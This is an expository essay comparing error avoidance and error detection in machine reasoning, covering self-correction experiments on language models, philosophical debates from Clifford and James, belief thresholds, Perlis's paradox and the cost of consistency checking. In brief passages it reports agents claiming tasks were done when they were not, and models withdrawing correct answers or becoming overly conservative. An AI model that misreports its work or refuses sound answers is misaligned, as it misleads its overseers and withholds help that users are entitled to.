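# Error Detection and Error Avoidance as Design Goals for Machine Reasoning Systems

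## What it means to avoid, detect and correct errors

A reasoning machine draws conclusions from statements it treats as true, and some of those statements will be false. Its designers can aim for error avoidance, which means building the system so that it does not form false beliefs or does not assert them. Or they can accept that some false beliefs will form and build the system to detect and correct them. Most real systems do some of both. But the time, computing power and engineering effort used for one goal are not available for the other, and it is not obvious how to divide them.

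Hardware engineers faced a version of this problem early, because even carefully made components fail. In 1967 Algirdas Avižienis combined spare-copy techniques with error detection, fault diagnosis and recovery, and developed the idea of a fault-tolerant system, which keeps working after an internal fault. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues later listed fault prevention, fault tolerance, fault removal and fault forecasting as separate means to a dependable system in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A false belief can be harder to spot than a failed component, because a system uses false beliefs the same way it uses true ones.

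### Four jobs and a locked door

Suppose an assistant program on someone's phone holds the belief that a hardware shop closes at eight, when it closes at six. The phone's owner needs a key cut, so the assistant plans for them to leave at 7:15 and arrive at 7:40, twenty minutes before the supposed closing time.

The assistant took the false closing time from an old directory listing. A stricter program would have avoided this error by accepting opening hours only from the shop's own website, or by abstaining, which means holding no belief about the closing time until better evidence came in.

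The assistant failed to prevent the error, but it can still detect it. At 7:15 a map service marks the shop as closed, which conflicts with the plan, so something is wrong. The closing time may be false, the map may be out of date or show a different branch, or the phone's clock may be off. Identifying the source of the error is called localisation, and the assistant could easily get this wrong by attributing the error to the map.

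If the assistant gets that right too, it still has to correct the error. It has to withdraw or replace the false belief, and repair whatever it built on that belief. It might replace "eight" with "seven", which is also false. Or it might store the right time but leave the old reminder in the calendar, so that its owner arrives at 7:40 and finds the door locked.

A system can also correct an error without detecting it. If the assistant refreshes every opening time overnight, it will overwrite the false one without having identified it as false.

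Language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text) show the same separations. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three models solve 500 school maths problems and then tested each model on its own wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong (81.5%) but fixed only 45 (26.8%). Claude 3 Haiku labelled just 15 of its 148 as wrong but fixed 43, apparently because a fresh attempt sometimes produces the right answer whether or not the model has flagged a mistake. These are small, old models, and Li counted detections only among wrong solutions, so a model that labelled every solution as wrong would have scored 100%. This may partly explain GPT-3.5's high detection score, but it does not weaken Haiku's result.

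Li also gave each model a hint about where the error was, based on the model's own guess. GPT-3.5's success rate fell to 15.5% and Haiku's to 12.8%. Li writes that the hints hurt every model, but by the paper's own count the third, DeepSeek, went from 5 fixes out of 30 to 8. Bad localisation may be worse than none, because it sends the repair to the wrong place.

Much stronger models do much better but still fail in some cases at each stage. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read chains of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, marked where they went wrong and wrote replacement steps. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a sample of 48 marked places. It confirmed 42 as real errors and judged the replacement accurate in 33 of those, so localisation and repair both succeeded in 69% of the sample. Astra did not have to detect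 which answers were wrong, because the researchers had already graded them. These rates are approximate, since the sample is small and the checker was itself a language model.

### What a program's belief is

The question is easy to answer for a program that stores sentences. The assistant's memory contains a line that amounts to "the shop closes at 20:00", and the planning part of the program treats that line as true. An engineer can find the line, delete it and see what changes. But being stored is not enough to make a sentence a belief. A shopping list is also stored text, and it isn't false just because the milk is not yet in the fridge. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a belief as the kind of representation that is defective if it isn't true.

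A language model has no such line to look up. It stores what it has learned in a very large collection of numbers, and the sentence about the shop appears only when the model produces it. One option is to define belief by behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) follows the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel in saying that a model believes a statement if it consistently outputs that statement, or an equivalent one, when asked about it directly. This is easy to test, but it leaves out a case that matters for the errand, where the model answers "six" to a direct question and then plans for eight. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard. They look for a representation inside the model and propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the criteria for calling it belief-like. A representation that played no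 part in planning the errand would fail the criterion of use.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers and decisions are consistent enough to make it useful to speak of its beliefs. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a given player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions will score higher. For each case they gave the model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They assumed that all 16 responses depended on one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of a yes equal *a* + *b* × (the log-odds of *z*), where *a* and *b* together set the threshold and sharpness for that request, and *z* is the same for every request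 about the case. They estimated *z* from some of the responses and predicted the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. According to interpretationism, a view in philosophy, having beliefs consists only in this kind of predictability. For anyone who thinks belief requires a specific inner state, the result is at most suggestive. The result covers only questions with two possible answers. A model's degree of belief also shifted as it reasoned, so the same model can have different beliefs in different runs.

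To compare designs, we can define a belief simply as a statement that a system stores or acts on as true. For a language model, this means an answer or an intermediate claim that it relies on.

### Inconsistency as a symptom

A model could pass Smolin and Wilder's test perfectly and still be wrong about every patient, because the test compares the model's responses with one another, not with the condition of the patients' kidneys. Checking for inconsistency, the most natural sign of error for a system to look for among its own beliefs, has the same limitation.

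A set of beliefs is inconsistent if its members cannot all be true together. At 7:15 the assistant believes that the shop is open until eight, that the map service is accurate, and that the map service marks the shop as closed. The assistant can work out from these beliefs alone that at least one of them is false, which makes inconsistency a valuable symptom of error. But it cannot use logic to work out which beliefs are false, or how many. It can even restore consistency by giving up its belief that the map service is accurate, which removes a true belief and keeps the false one.

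Consistency does not show that beliefs are true. Before the assistant used the map service, it believed that the shop closes at eight, that the bus takes 25 minutes and that the shop has a working key-cutting machine. These beliefs are consistent, but all three could be false. Passing a consistency check, which takes a lot of computation for a large store of beliefs, therefore shows only that the beliefs are compatible. To detect a consistent falsehood, the system needs something new to compare it with, such as a map, a phone call or a locked door.

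Even when an inconsistency appears, it may appear later than the mistake that caused it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this problem in language models' chains of reasoning in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. The usual step-by-step checker tests whether the problem and the steps accepted so far support each new step, and flags the first step that fails. An early mistake can pass this test, and later steps can follow validly from it until one produces an inconsistency. The checker then flags that later step instead of the original mistake. Wang and colleagues add a test of whether each step gives a valid basis for the next one. They prove that a checker that uses only the problem and earlier steps cannot always find the earliest point at which an error becomes visible. The proof needs only two chains whose steps appear equally well supported by what comes before but differ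 in how well they support what comes after.

The extra question would not reveal the error about the shop's closing time either, since leaving at 7:15 is sensible if the shop is open until eight. For such cases, Wang and colleagues need a further stage in which their program compares several earlier steps as possible origins of the failure.

Inconsistency also arises when a correction is incomplete. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models often take in a new fact without updating related beliefs.

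### Monitoring and control

Noticing that a belief may be wrong and doing something about it are different abilities, and psychologists have a standard way of separating them. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) described human memory as a system with two levels. The object level learns and remembers, and the meta-level contains a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow of instructions in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an activity. They compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

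Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens mention a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. An assistant has this useless kind of monitoring if it records "low confidence in opening hours" in a log that its planner never reads. An assistant that phones every shop before every errand has control without monitoring, because it does not base its calls on any reading of its own state.

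Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds, and argued that even a distorted reading can guide behaviour. A distorted reading can also lead to poor decisions. In one experiment they describe, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall all of them, and then recalled 49%.

Psychologists use "metacognition" for the whole loop, in which a system observes its own reasoning and uses what it observes to change course. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metacognition in LLMs* that writers on language models often use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. "Self-monitoring" is a plainer term for the whole loop.

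Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested monitoring and control in 20 language models. After each of 452 questions, the model had to keep or withdraw its answer. Its score was the withdrawal rate for incorrect answers minus the rate for correct ones, so a model scored high if it withdrew many of its wrong answers and few of its right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 39 percentage points. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini line, kept about 95% or more of their answers, right or wrong, and scored near zero. Cacioli calls this pattern consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring at all, since the test records only the decision. Cacioli also ran each model only once.

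The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports less evidence for control than for monitoring. It also describes agents (language models that take actions through software) that reported tasks as done when the state of the system showed they were not. One remedy is to put the control outside the model. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) does this by asking the model for its feeling of knowing the answer before it tries a problem, then passing that signal to a separate learned rule that governs the attempts.

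### Where to spend the effort

None of this determines how much effort a designer should put into preventing errors and how much into finding them later. William James described believing truth and avoiding error as two separate laws, and a system can avoid error completely by believing nothing.

A cautious system loses true beliefs along with false ones. An assistant that accepts a shop's closing time only after a phone call will hold very few false closing times, but it will have no closing time for most shops. The extreme case in Cacioli's test is DeepSeek R1, which withdrew 91 to 99% of its answers although nearly all of them were right. Akinrele and colleagues note that efforts to make models decline when unsure can leave them too conservative.

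Checking takes time and computing power. Machines can often reflect more than people can, but computation still costs money, as Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imagining and building wise machines*. Checks also flag some true beliefs as false, and when most beliefs are true, these false alarms can outnumber the errors caught. Suppose an assistant holds 1,000 beliefs, 20 of them false, and runs a check that catches 90% of false beliefs and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The check will flag 18 false beliefs and 49 true ones. If the assistant drops every flagged belief, it loses more than two true beliefs for every false one it removes. If it investigates each flag instead, it spends most of that work on true beliefs.

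The stakes also matter. A trip to a closed shop wastes an evening, and the assistant can try again tomorrow with better information. But a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered, so detecting the error afterwards is worth much less. How best to divide effort between avoiding and detecting errors probably depends on how common errors are, how good the available checks are, and whether there will be time to repair the damage.

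Some of the evidence on this question comes from philosophical arguments for each goal and theorems about what a system can establish about its own beliefs. The rest comes from programs, built since the 1970s, that track or monitor their own reasoning, and from experiments on language models and agents up to late 2026.

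## Arguments from epistemology for each goal

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long disagreed about how much evidence a belief needs. The two best-known positions date from the late nineteenth century. They concern people's beliefs, often religious ones, but much of the reasoning applies to any system that has to accept or reject statements before it can be sure of them.

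### Clifford's demand and James's reply

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who prepares to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. The owner suspects that the ship needs an expensive overhaul, but he talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many storms it has survived. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe. Clifford argues that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because his guilt depends on how he came to hold the belief. Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." He adds that someone too busy to study the evidence should not hold the belief.

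William James (1896), in *The Will to Believe*, replied that this rule serves only one of two separate laws, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" An assistant that gives up its false belief about a shop's closing time has escaped an error but may still not know the true time. James compares someone who puts avoiding error first to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He thinks that, since we are certain to make some mistakes however careful we are, it is healthier to take them lightly. He also denies that reason alone can settle which law comes first. In his view, a person who would rather believe nothing than believe a lie is expressing a fear of being duped, and other people fear other things more.

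In science, James writes, there is seldom any hurry, and it is wise to suspend judgement until the evidence comes in. He defends believing ahead of the evidence when evidence cannot settle the question and the choice is living, forced and momentous. A choice is living if both options seem possible to the person choosing, and forced if choosing is unavoidable. It is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is irreversible. One of his examples is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole, where someone who hesitates until the ship has left loses the opportunity just as someone who refuses does.

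An engineer would probably do the opposite and accept uncertain beliefs where mistakes are easy to undo. James also gives an example of this, in which a chemist believes a hypothesis enough to spend a year testing it and loses only the year if the tests are inconclusive. But suspending judgement can also be irreversible, as in his example of the polar expedition.

Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, separates two arguments that James mixes together in his essay. One is that a belief can help make itself true, as when someone makes a friend by assuming that the other person likes him. The other is that both believing and not believing carry a risk. An assistant's belief that a shop is open has no effect on whether it is, so the argument from risk is the one that matters for most machine beliefs.

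Hookway (2011), in *James's Epistemology and the Will to Believe*, reads Clifford as giving absolute priority to avoiding error, and James as choosing on each occasion whether to pursue truth or avoid error. Hookway finds it more plausible to treat truth and the avoidance of error as two values whose weights vary with the circumstances, which lets us use those weights in calculations.

### The threshold for belief

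Suppose a system gains *R* if it believes something true, loses *W* if it believes something false, and gets zero if it suspends judgement. If a statement has probability *p* of being true, the expected value of believing it is *pR* − (1 − *p*)*W*. Believing is better than suspending judgement when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *W* / (*R* + *W*).

With *R* = 1 and *W* = 9, the threshold is 0.9. If the assistant thinks there is a 95% chance that the shop closes at six, belief has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. At 85%, the expected value is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5, so the assistant should suspend judgement. The same arithmetic underlies scoring rules that give a language model more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer.

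The threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *R*. If being wrong is 99 times as bad as being right is good, the threshold is 0.99. As *W* grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and in the limit the system believes only what is certain. If *W* = 0, it believes everything that has any chance of being true.

The formula also makes Clifford's rule less vague, since he never says how much evidence is sufficient. Hookway points out that the amount could depend on what the belief is used for. A vague memory of seeing lasagne in the pantry is enough for an ordinary shopping trip, but not when tomorrow's important dinner depends on it. If "sufficient" means "enough to pass the threshold", Clifford and James can both accept the rule and disagree only about the size of *W*.

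In *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), Richard Pettigrew models an agent that can believe a statement, disbelieve it or suspend judgement on it. A correct belief or disbelief scores *R*, an incorrect one scores −*W*, and suspending judgement scores 0. The scores for separate statements add up. Suppose the agent believes both that the shop is open and that it is not. Exactly one of these is true, so the agent is certain to score *R* − *W*. If *W* is larger than *R*, the agent would do better to suspend judgement on both. If *R* is at least as large as *W*, this objection to believing both statements no longer applies.

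James's laws also affect what an agent does when it has no evidence, and so no obvious probabilities to put into the formula. Pettigrew handles this case with the Hurwicz criterion from decision theory, which gives weight λ to a choice's best possible outcome and 1 − λ to its worst. A high λ suits someone who cares most about finding truth. His example has nine statements, exactly one of them true, and a *W* three times as large as *R*. Suppose, for instance, that a spare key is in one of nine lockers and the agent has no idea which. With *R* = 1 and *W* = 3, the scores are as follows.

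| What the agent does | Best score | Worst score | Preferred when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that the key is in one particular locker and disbelieves the other eight | 9 | 1 | λ is above 3/4 |
| Suspends judgement on one locker and disbelieves the other eight | 8 | 4 | λ is between 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Disbelieves all nine | 5 | 5 | λ is below 1/4 |

Suppose a key is in one of nine lockers. An agent that cares most about the worst case believes of each locker that the key is not there, because it will then be right about eight lockers and wrong about one, wherever the key is. Its beliefs therefore cannot all be true. An agent can try to avoid error in each belief, or too many errors in total, without aiming for consistency.

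In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) argues that people with different attitudes to this kind of risk can rationally hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence. If he is right, two designers could choose different thresholds for the same program without either making a mistake.

Some philosophers reject the idea that belief is just a high enough probability. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, argues that someone can rationally be certain of a statement without believing it. A designer can use the formula as a policy for which statements a program should store and act on without settling this question.

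### Adding time

Both of James's laws apply to a belief at a single moment. They do not distinguish between a false belief that a system will drop tomorrow and one it will keep for years, although the whole case for error detection depends on that difference.

We can add time with a simple model, which is an illustration rather than a published result. Suppose a false belief causes a loss of *w* in each period the system holds it, and the system's checks catch it with probability *d* per period. The system then holds the belief for 1/*d* periods on average, so the expected loss is *w*/*d*. If we replace *W* with *w*/*d*, the threshold becomes *w* / (*w* + *Rd*).

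Let *R* = 1 and *w* = 0.5. If *d* is 0.05, a false belief lasts 20 periods on average and causes a total loss of 10, so the threshold for accepting a statement is about 0.91. If *d* is 0.5, the false belief lasts two periods on average and causes a loss of 1, so the threshold falls to 0.5. With good checks, the system can accept a statement that is only slightly more likely than not to be true, even though the loss per period from a false belief, *w*, is unchanged.

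This result generously assumes that the checks use no resources and never flag a true belief, and that the harm stops as soon as the system detects the error. We can drop the assumption about false alarms by supposing that a true belief yields *r* in each period until the checks wrongly remove it, which happens with probability *f* per period. The true belief then yields *r*/*f* on average, and the threshold becomes *wf* / (*wf* + *rd*). The checks now affect the threshold only through the ratio of *d* to *f*. If a more sensitive check is ten times as likely to catch a false belief but also ten times as likely to remove a true one, the threshold stays the same.

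### A thousand beliefs at once

The threshold applies to beliefs one at a time, which leads to the preface paradox when there are many of them. An author may believe every sentence in her book and still write in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

If a system has 1,000 independent beliefs, each 99% likely to be true, we should expect ten of them to be false. The chance that all 1,000 are true is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With *R* = 1 and *W* = 9, every belief passes the threshold of 0.9, and the whole set has an expected score of 990 − 90 = 900. But the statement "at least one of these beliefs is false" is 99.996% likely to be true, so it passes too, and if the system accepts it, its 1,001 beliefs are inconsistent.

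The system could restore consistency by giving up all 1,000 beliefs, but its score would then fall to zero. It could instead raise its threshold for belief. For an even chance that all 1,000 are true, each would have to be about 99.93% likely, which corresponds to treating an error as roughly 1,400 times as bad as a true belief is good. These figures assume the beliefs are independent. If the beliefs were either all true or all false, the expected number of falsehoods would still be ten, but the chance that all were true would be 99%.

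Perlis (1986), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, turned a version of this puzzle into a theorem about programs that use default reasoning. Such a program concludes what is typically true unless it has a reason not to. If it learns that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety can fly, but it has to withdraw that conclusion if it then learns that Tweety is an ostrich. Perlis counts a statement as a belief if the program would use it as a step in planning what to do.

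David Israel argued in 1980 that any sensible reasoner believes that some of its beliefs are false, and that this makes its beliefs inconsistent. Perlis pointed out that "some of my beliefs are false" contradicts a reasoner's other beliefs only if the reasoner also knows exactly what all its beliefs are, which it usually has no way to work out. So he replaced "all my beliefs" with the reasoner's own past default conclusions, which a program can list.

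He calls a reasoner recollective if it can list every default conclusion it has drawn and knows which of them it still holds. A reasoner is Socratic if it believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still holds is false. A reasoner that is both can list the conclusions it still holds, *B*₁ to *B*ₖ. It believes each statement on this list, and it also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, so no reasoner can be recollective, Socratic and consistent.

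Perlis illustrates the theorem with a zookeeper who has recorded 1,000 birds as healthy and able to fly. He will not leave any cage open, because he believes of each bird that it can fly. Yet he worries when the vet is late, because he also believes that some of the birds are ill and cannot fly. A program that used a standard default logic to do his job might conclude that one bird after another can fly, until only the last remained. Since it also has the premise that at least one bird cannot fly, it would then have to conclude that the last bird is sick, only because it considered that bird last.

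Perlis expects a realistic reasoner to move in and out of inconsistency as it finds and corrects its errors. He does not suggest making programs forget that they are fallible, but wants methods for reasoning safely while their beliefs are inconsistent. Such methods are necessary because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The zookeeper avoids deriving one by refusing to combine his beliefs about single birds into the belief that all of them can fly.

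Chan (1992), in *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox*, objects that Perlis asks too much of a Socratic reasoner. A rational agent need only believe that some of its beliefs are possibly or probably false, which it can do consistently. Chan also argues that the keeper's behaviour makes sense without inconsistent beliefs once we consider the consequences of a mistake. If a closed cage does a sick eagle no harm, the keeper should close it unless he is certain that the eagle is sick. But if a sick eagle would die in a closed cage, and its health matters more than ten times as much as keeping it in the zoo, he should open the cage even if there is only a 10% chance that the eagle is sick. Chan concludes that default assumptions are rational only when the penalty for a mistake is low, which is close to what the threshold formula implies.

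Chan's solution works for a system that keeps a probability with each belief. It does not help much if the system stores every statement that passes a threshold. In the example of 1,000 beliefs, "at least one of these is false" is more likely to be true than any one of the 1,000, so a system that stores them has no good reason to leave it out. A consistency check on the whole set would then always report an inconsistency. To be useful, the check has to look for conflicts among a few beliefs, where only a few could be the source of the error.

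### The case for repair

If a reasoner will contain errors anyway, it needs a way to repair them, but it must still decide how much to check in advance. *On Default Handling* (Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1986) compares two designs. A check-first program tests each default conclusion for consistency with its other beliefs before accepting it. A repair-later program accepts the conclusion immediately and looks for contradictions afterwards. The test takes about the same effort in both cases, but default conclusions are usually right, so the check-first program usually delays accepting a conclusion that will pass the test. The repair-later program can use the conclusion while the test is still running.

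A program that checks its conclusions before accepting them still needs to check them later. Suppose it concludes that an ostrich is a fast runner and is therefore safe from wolves. If it then learns that the ostrich has a broken leg, it has to withdraw both conclusions, however carefully it checked them at first.

Drapkin and colleagues also argue, though they admit the argument is tenuous, that checking first can protect false beliefs. Suppose someone tells a program that today is the last day of the world, and the program believes it. A check-first program will not conclude that the sun will rise tomorrow, because this conflicts with what it already believes. A repair-later program will draw the conclusion, detect the conflict and have a chance to reconsider what it was told.

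They concede that a program that repairs errors later can build on a false conclusion before it finds a contradiction. It may conclude that an ostrich can fly and therefore nests in trees, which leaves two false beliefs to correct. Their paper argues from examples and reports no experiment. The examples make a good case that later repair is necessary, but they do not show that checking first is useless. If the program has already recorded that the bird is an ostrich, a quick check would stop it from concluding that the bird nests in trees.

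Karl Popper's philosophy of science gives error detection a much larger role. Popper argued that no number of successful observations can prove a general law, but a single observation can refute it. He thought scientists learn by proposing bold theories and trying hard to refute them. He saw false theories as a normal part of inquiry, and considered it a serious failure to shield a theory from tests. A machine that followed this approach would propose risky hypotheses and concentrate on testing them. It would still have the problem of localisation, because the error behind a failed prediction may lie in the theory, the instrument or a background assumption.

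Popper's argument does not require a scientist to believe the theory under test. Hookway notes that Popper considered tentative acceptance appropriate for scientific opinions. Hookway also describes a stronger view from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that believing a hypothesis on less than conclusive evidence can be a good strategy because this leads to more thorough testing.

Clifford had already offered a way to get the tests without the belief. He allows, and sometimes requires, people to act on probabilities when the evidence does not justify belief, because the results may provide the missing evidence. But he does not account for the extra planning this involves. In Perlis's example, someone who has parked a car believes only that it is probably there if she looks up the buses in case it has gone, but believes that it is there if she makes no such provision. A system that acted only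 on probabilities would have to make some provision for error in every plan.

### The case for avoidance

Learning from a refutation helps only if there is still something to save. In Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief", a shipowner convinces himself that his ship is safe, and the decisive evidence against this comes only when it sinks and the passengers drown. A machine can make smaller irreversible errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

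We can add this kind of harm to the model as an immediate loss of 9 from acting on a false belief, which no later correction recovers. *R* is still 1 and *w* is still 0.5. If the checks catch 5% of false beliefs per period, the total expected loss from a false belief is 19 and the threshold is 0.95. If they catch 50%, the loss is 10 and the threshold is about 0.91. Even if they caught every false belief in its first period, the threshold would still be just above 0.9. Better detection therefore hardly changes the threshold, although it made a large difference before this harm was added.

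A false belief can also weaken the believer's ability to detect it. Clifford considers the objection that the shipowner's real fault was failing to inspect the ship, and that he could have believed whatever he liked as long as he inspected it. Clifford replies that nobody who holds a strong belief can investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt. He adds that each belief makes us readier to accept others like it, and that believing for bad reasons weakens our ability to weigh evidence.

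This claim is about human psychology, and a program has no pride to protect. But something similar can happen when a program uses its beliefs to decide which evidence to trust. If the assistant keeps its false belief about the closing time and decides that the map service is unreliable, it also loses a source that could have exposed its other errors.

So far, the chance of detection in the model has been the same in every period. Suppose instead that it starts at 0.5 and halves each period, because the false belief affects more and more of what the system uses for checking. The system will then never catch about 29% of its false beliefs. Each of these adds a loss of *w* in every period, so the expected total loss has no upper limit.

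Leaving old beliefs alone until something casts doubt on them carries a related danger. Hookway finds this policy in James's later work and calls it epistemic conservatism. It saves a great deal of checking, but it lets a false belief survive for a long time if it fits well with the others. Clifford wanted people to keep testing even their settled beliefs, so his strict standard for accepting a belief does not replace later checks.

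Arguments like these can show which quantities matter, but not what their values are. Clifford and Perlis recommend different amounts of caution, as one would expect when Clifford's example is a ship full of people and Perlis's is a record of birds. A designer has to choose how bad an error is compared with a missed truth, and on Pettigrew's view there may be more than one rational choice. The other quantities are facts about a particular machine and its work: how often its new beliefs are false, how long the false ones survive, how many true ones its checks remove and how much damage remains after a correction. The chance of detecting a false belief also depends on how many of its beliefs the machine has the resources to check.

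## Complexity results on the cost of checking every belief

The most thorough way to look for errors in a store of beliefs is an audit, which checks the whole store. An audit for consistency needs only logic and the beliefs themselves, but the work can grow so fast with the number of beliefs that no possible computer could finish it. This limits how far a designer can rely on error detection.

### Conflicts that pairs do not show

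The easiest check compares beliefs two at a time. A store of 1,000 beliefs contains 499,500 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. But some conflicts appear only among three or more beliefs. Suppose an assistant program believes that today is a public holiday (*p*), that the hardware shop is closed if today is a public holiday (*if p then q*), and that the shop is not closed (*not q*). Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot.

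Comparing beliefs three at a time would catch this conflict but miss larger ones. In the earlier example of a key known to be in one of nine lockers, a system that disbelieves each of the nine locations holds ten beliefs that can't all be true, although any nine of them are consistent. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten beliefs from 1,000, so checking every group of ten is infeasible.

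A program can avoid checking each group separately by testing all the beliefs at once, since every group within a consistent set is also consistent. The simplest test uses a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes all of them true. The holiday example has two basic statements, so its table has four lines.

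| Holiday today (*p*) | Shop closed (*q*) | Belief: *p* | Belief: if *p* then *q* | Belief: not *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true |

At least one of the three beliefs is false on every line, so they are inconsistent. But any two of them are both true on some line, so checking the beliefs in pairs does not detect the inconsistency.

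A truth table for *n* independent basic statements, each of which could be true or false whatever the others are, has 2^*n* lines. Each added statement doubles the number of lines, because every existing line needs one version in which the new statement is true and another in which it is false. Ten statements need 1,024 lines, twenty need about a million, and sixty need more lines than there have been seconds since the big bang.

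### An ideal computer and 138 propositions

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) calculated how much of a truth table the best imaginable computer could check. His computer checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10^23 lines per second. Running for the whole history of the universe, which he took to be 20 billion years (about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds), it would check about 1.8 × 10^41 lines. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41, so the computer would have checked only about half of them.

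The result depends little on the exact assumptions. Physicists now put the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years, which lowers the smallest number of propositions the computer could not check in that time from 138 to 137. A computer a billion times as fast could check only about 30 more.

A person has far more than 138 beliefs. In the same paper, Cherniak roughly estimated that a person has 100,000 entries of general knowledge, plus about two million memories of particular events. The number of lines in a truth table for 100,000 independent propositions is 30,103 digits long. Cherniak was criticizing a tradition in philosophy that treats people as perfectly consistent reasoners when interpreting what they say. He thought its supporters had worked with very small examples and assumed that whole minds would work the same way.

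His figures measure the cost of one slow method, though, and a better method might avoid most of the work.

### What NP-completeness means

Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call the class of such problems P. For *n* = 1,000, *n*³ is a billion, while 2^*n* has 302 digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the usual measure is the worst case, the most steps a method needs for any problem of a given size.

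The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a feasible number of steps. Testing beliefs in ordinary propositional logic for consistency is one of them. The proof that 1,000 beliefs are consistent can be a single line of the truth table, since a computer can quickly confirm that every belief is true on that line. Finding the line may be very hard, and if the beliefs are inconsistent, nobody knows a way to guarantee a short proof of that.

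A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. Cook (1971) showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* how to reduce every problem in NP to testing whether a formula is a tautology, meaning it is true on every line of its truth table. Beliefs are inconsistent exactly when "these beliefs are not all true" is a tautology, so a fast test for either property gives a fast test for the other. Testing for consistency, called satisfiability or SAT, became the first known NP-complete problem.

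A fast method for testing consistency would therefore also solve many other hard problems, such as deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given travel budget. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproven. If it is true, no consistency test can be both always correct and always fast.

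### How solvers avoid most of the work

Despite these results, engineers test large sets of statements for consistency every day. They use satisfiability solvers, which search for an assignment of truth values that makes every statement true, without writing out the full truth table.

Suppose a program believes that the first of 138 statements is true, that each statement implies the next, and that the last is false. Cherniak's ideal computer could not finish the truth table for these beliefs, but a solver can find the contradiction in 137 steps. It infers the second statement from the first, the third from the second, and so on until it infers the last, which the program believes is false. It finds the conflict in the holiday example the same way, in one step.

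Often nothing more follows directly, and the solver has to guess that some statement is true and work out the consequences. If these lead to a contradiction, the solver traces it back to the guesses that caused it, records a rule against that combination, and tries something else. One recorded rule can eliminate an enormous number of combinations of truth values. These solvers handle problems from circuit design and software checking with hundreds of thousands, and sometimes millions, of basic statements.

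They have also settled questions in mathematics. In 2016 a team with members at the University of Texas at Austin asked whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The team turned this into a consistency problem with one basic statement for each number, that it belongs to the first group. They found that such a split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but becomes impossible once 7,825 is included.

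The proof that no split exists was about 200 terabytes long, and researchers at the University of Southern Denmark used a supercomputer to check it. According to the university's article *Finally, the 10 billion-year mathematical brain teaser has been solved*, the task would have taken a mathematician 10 billion years of waking time. Checking the positive answer for 7,824 requires only a list of each number's group.

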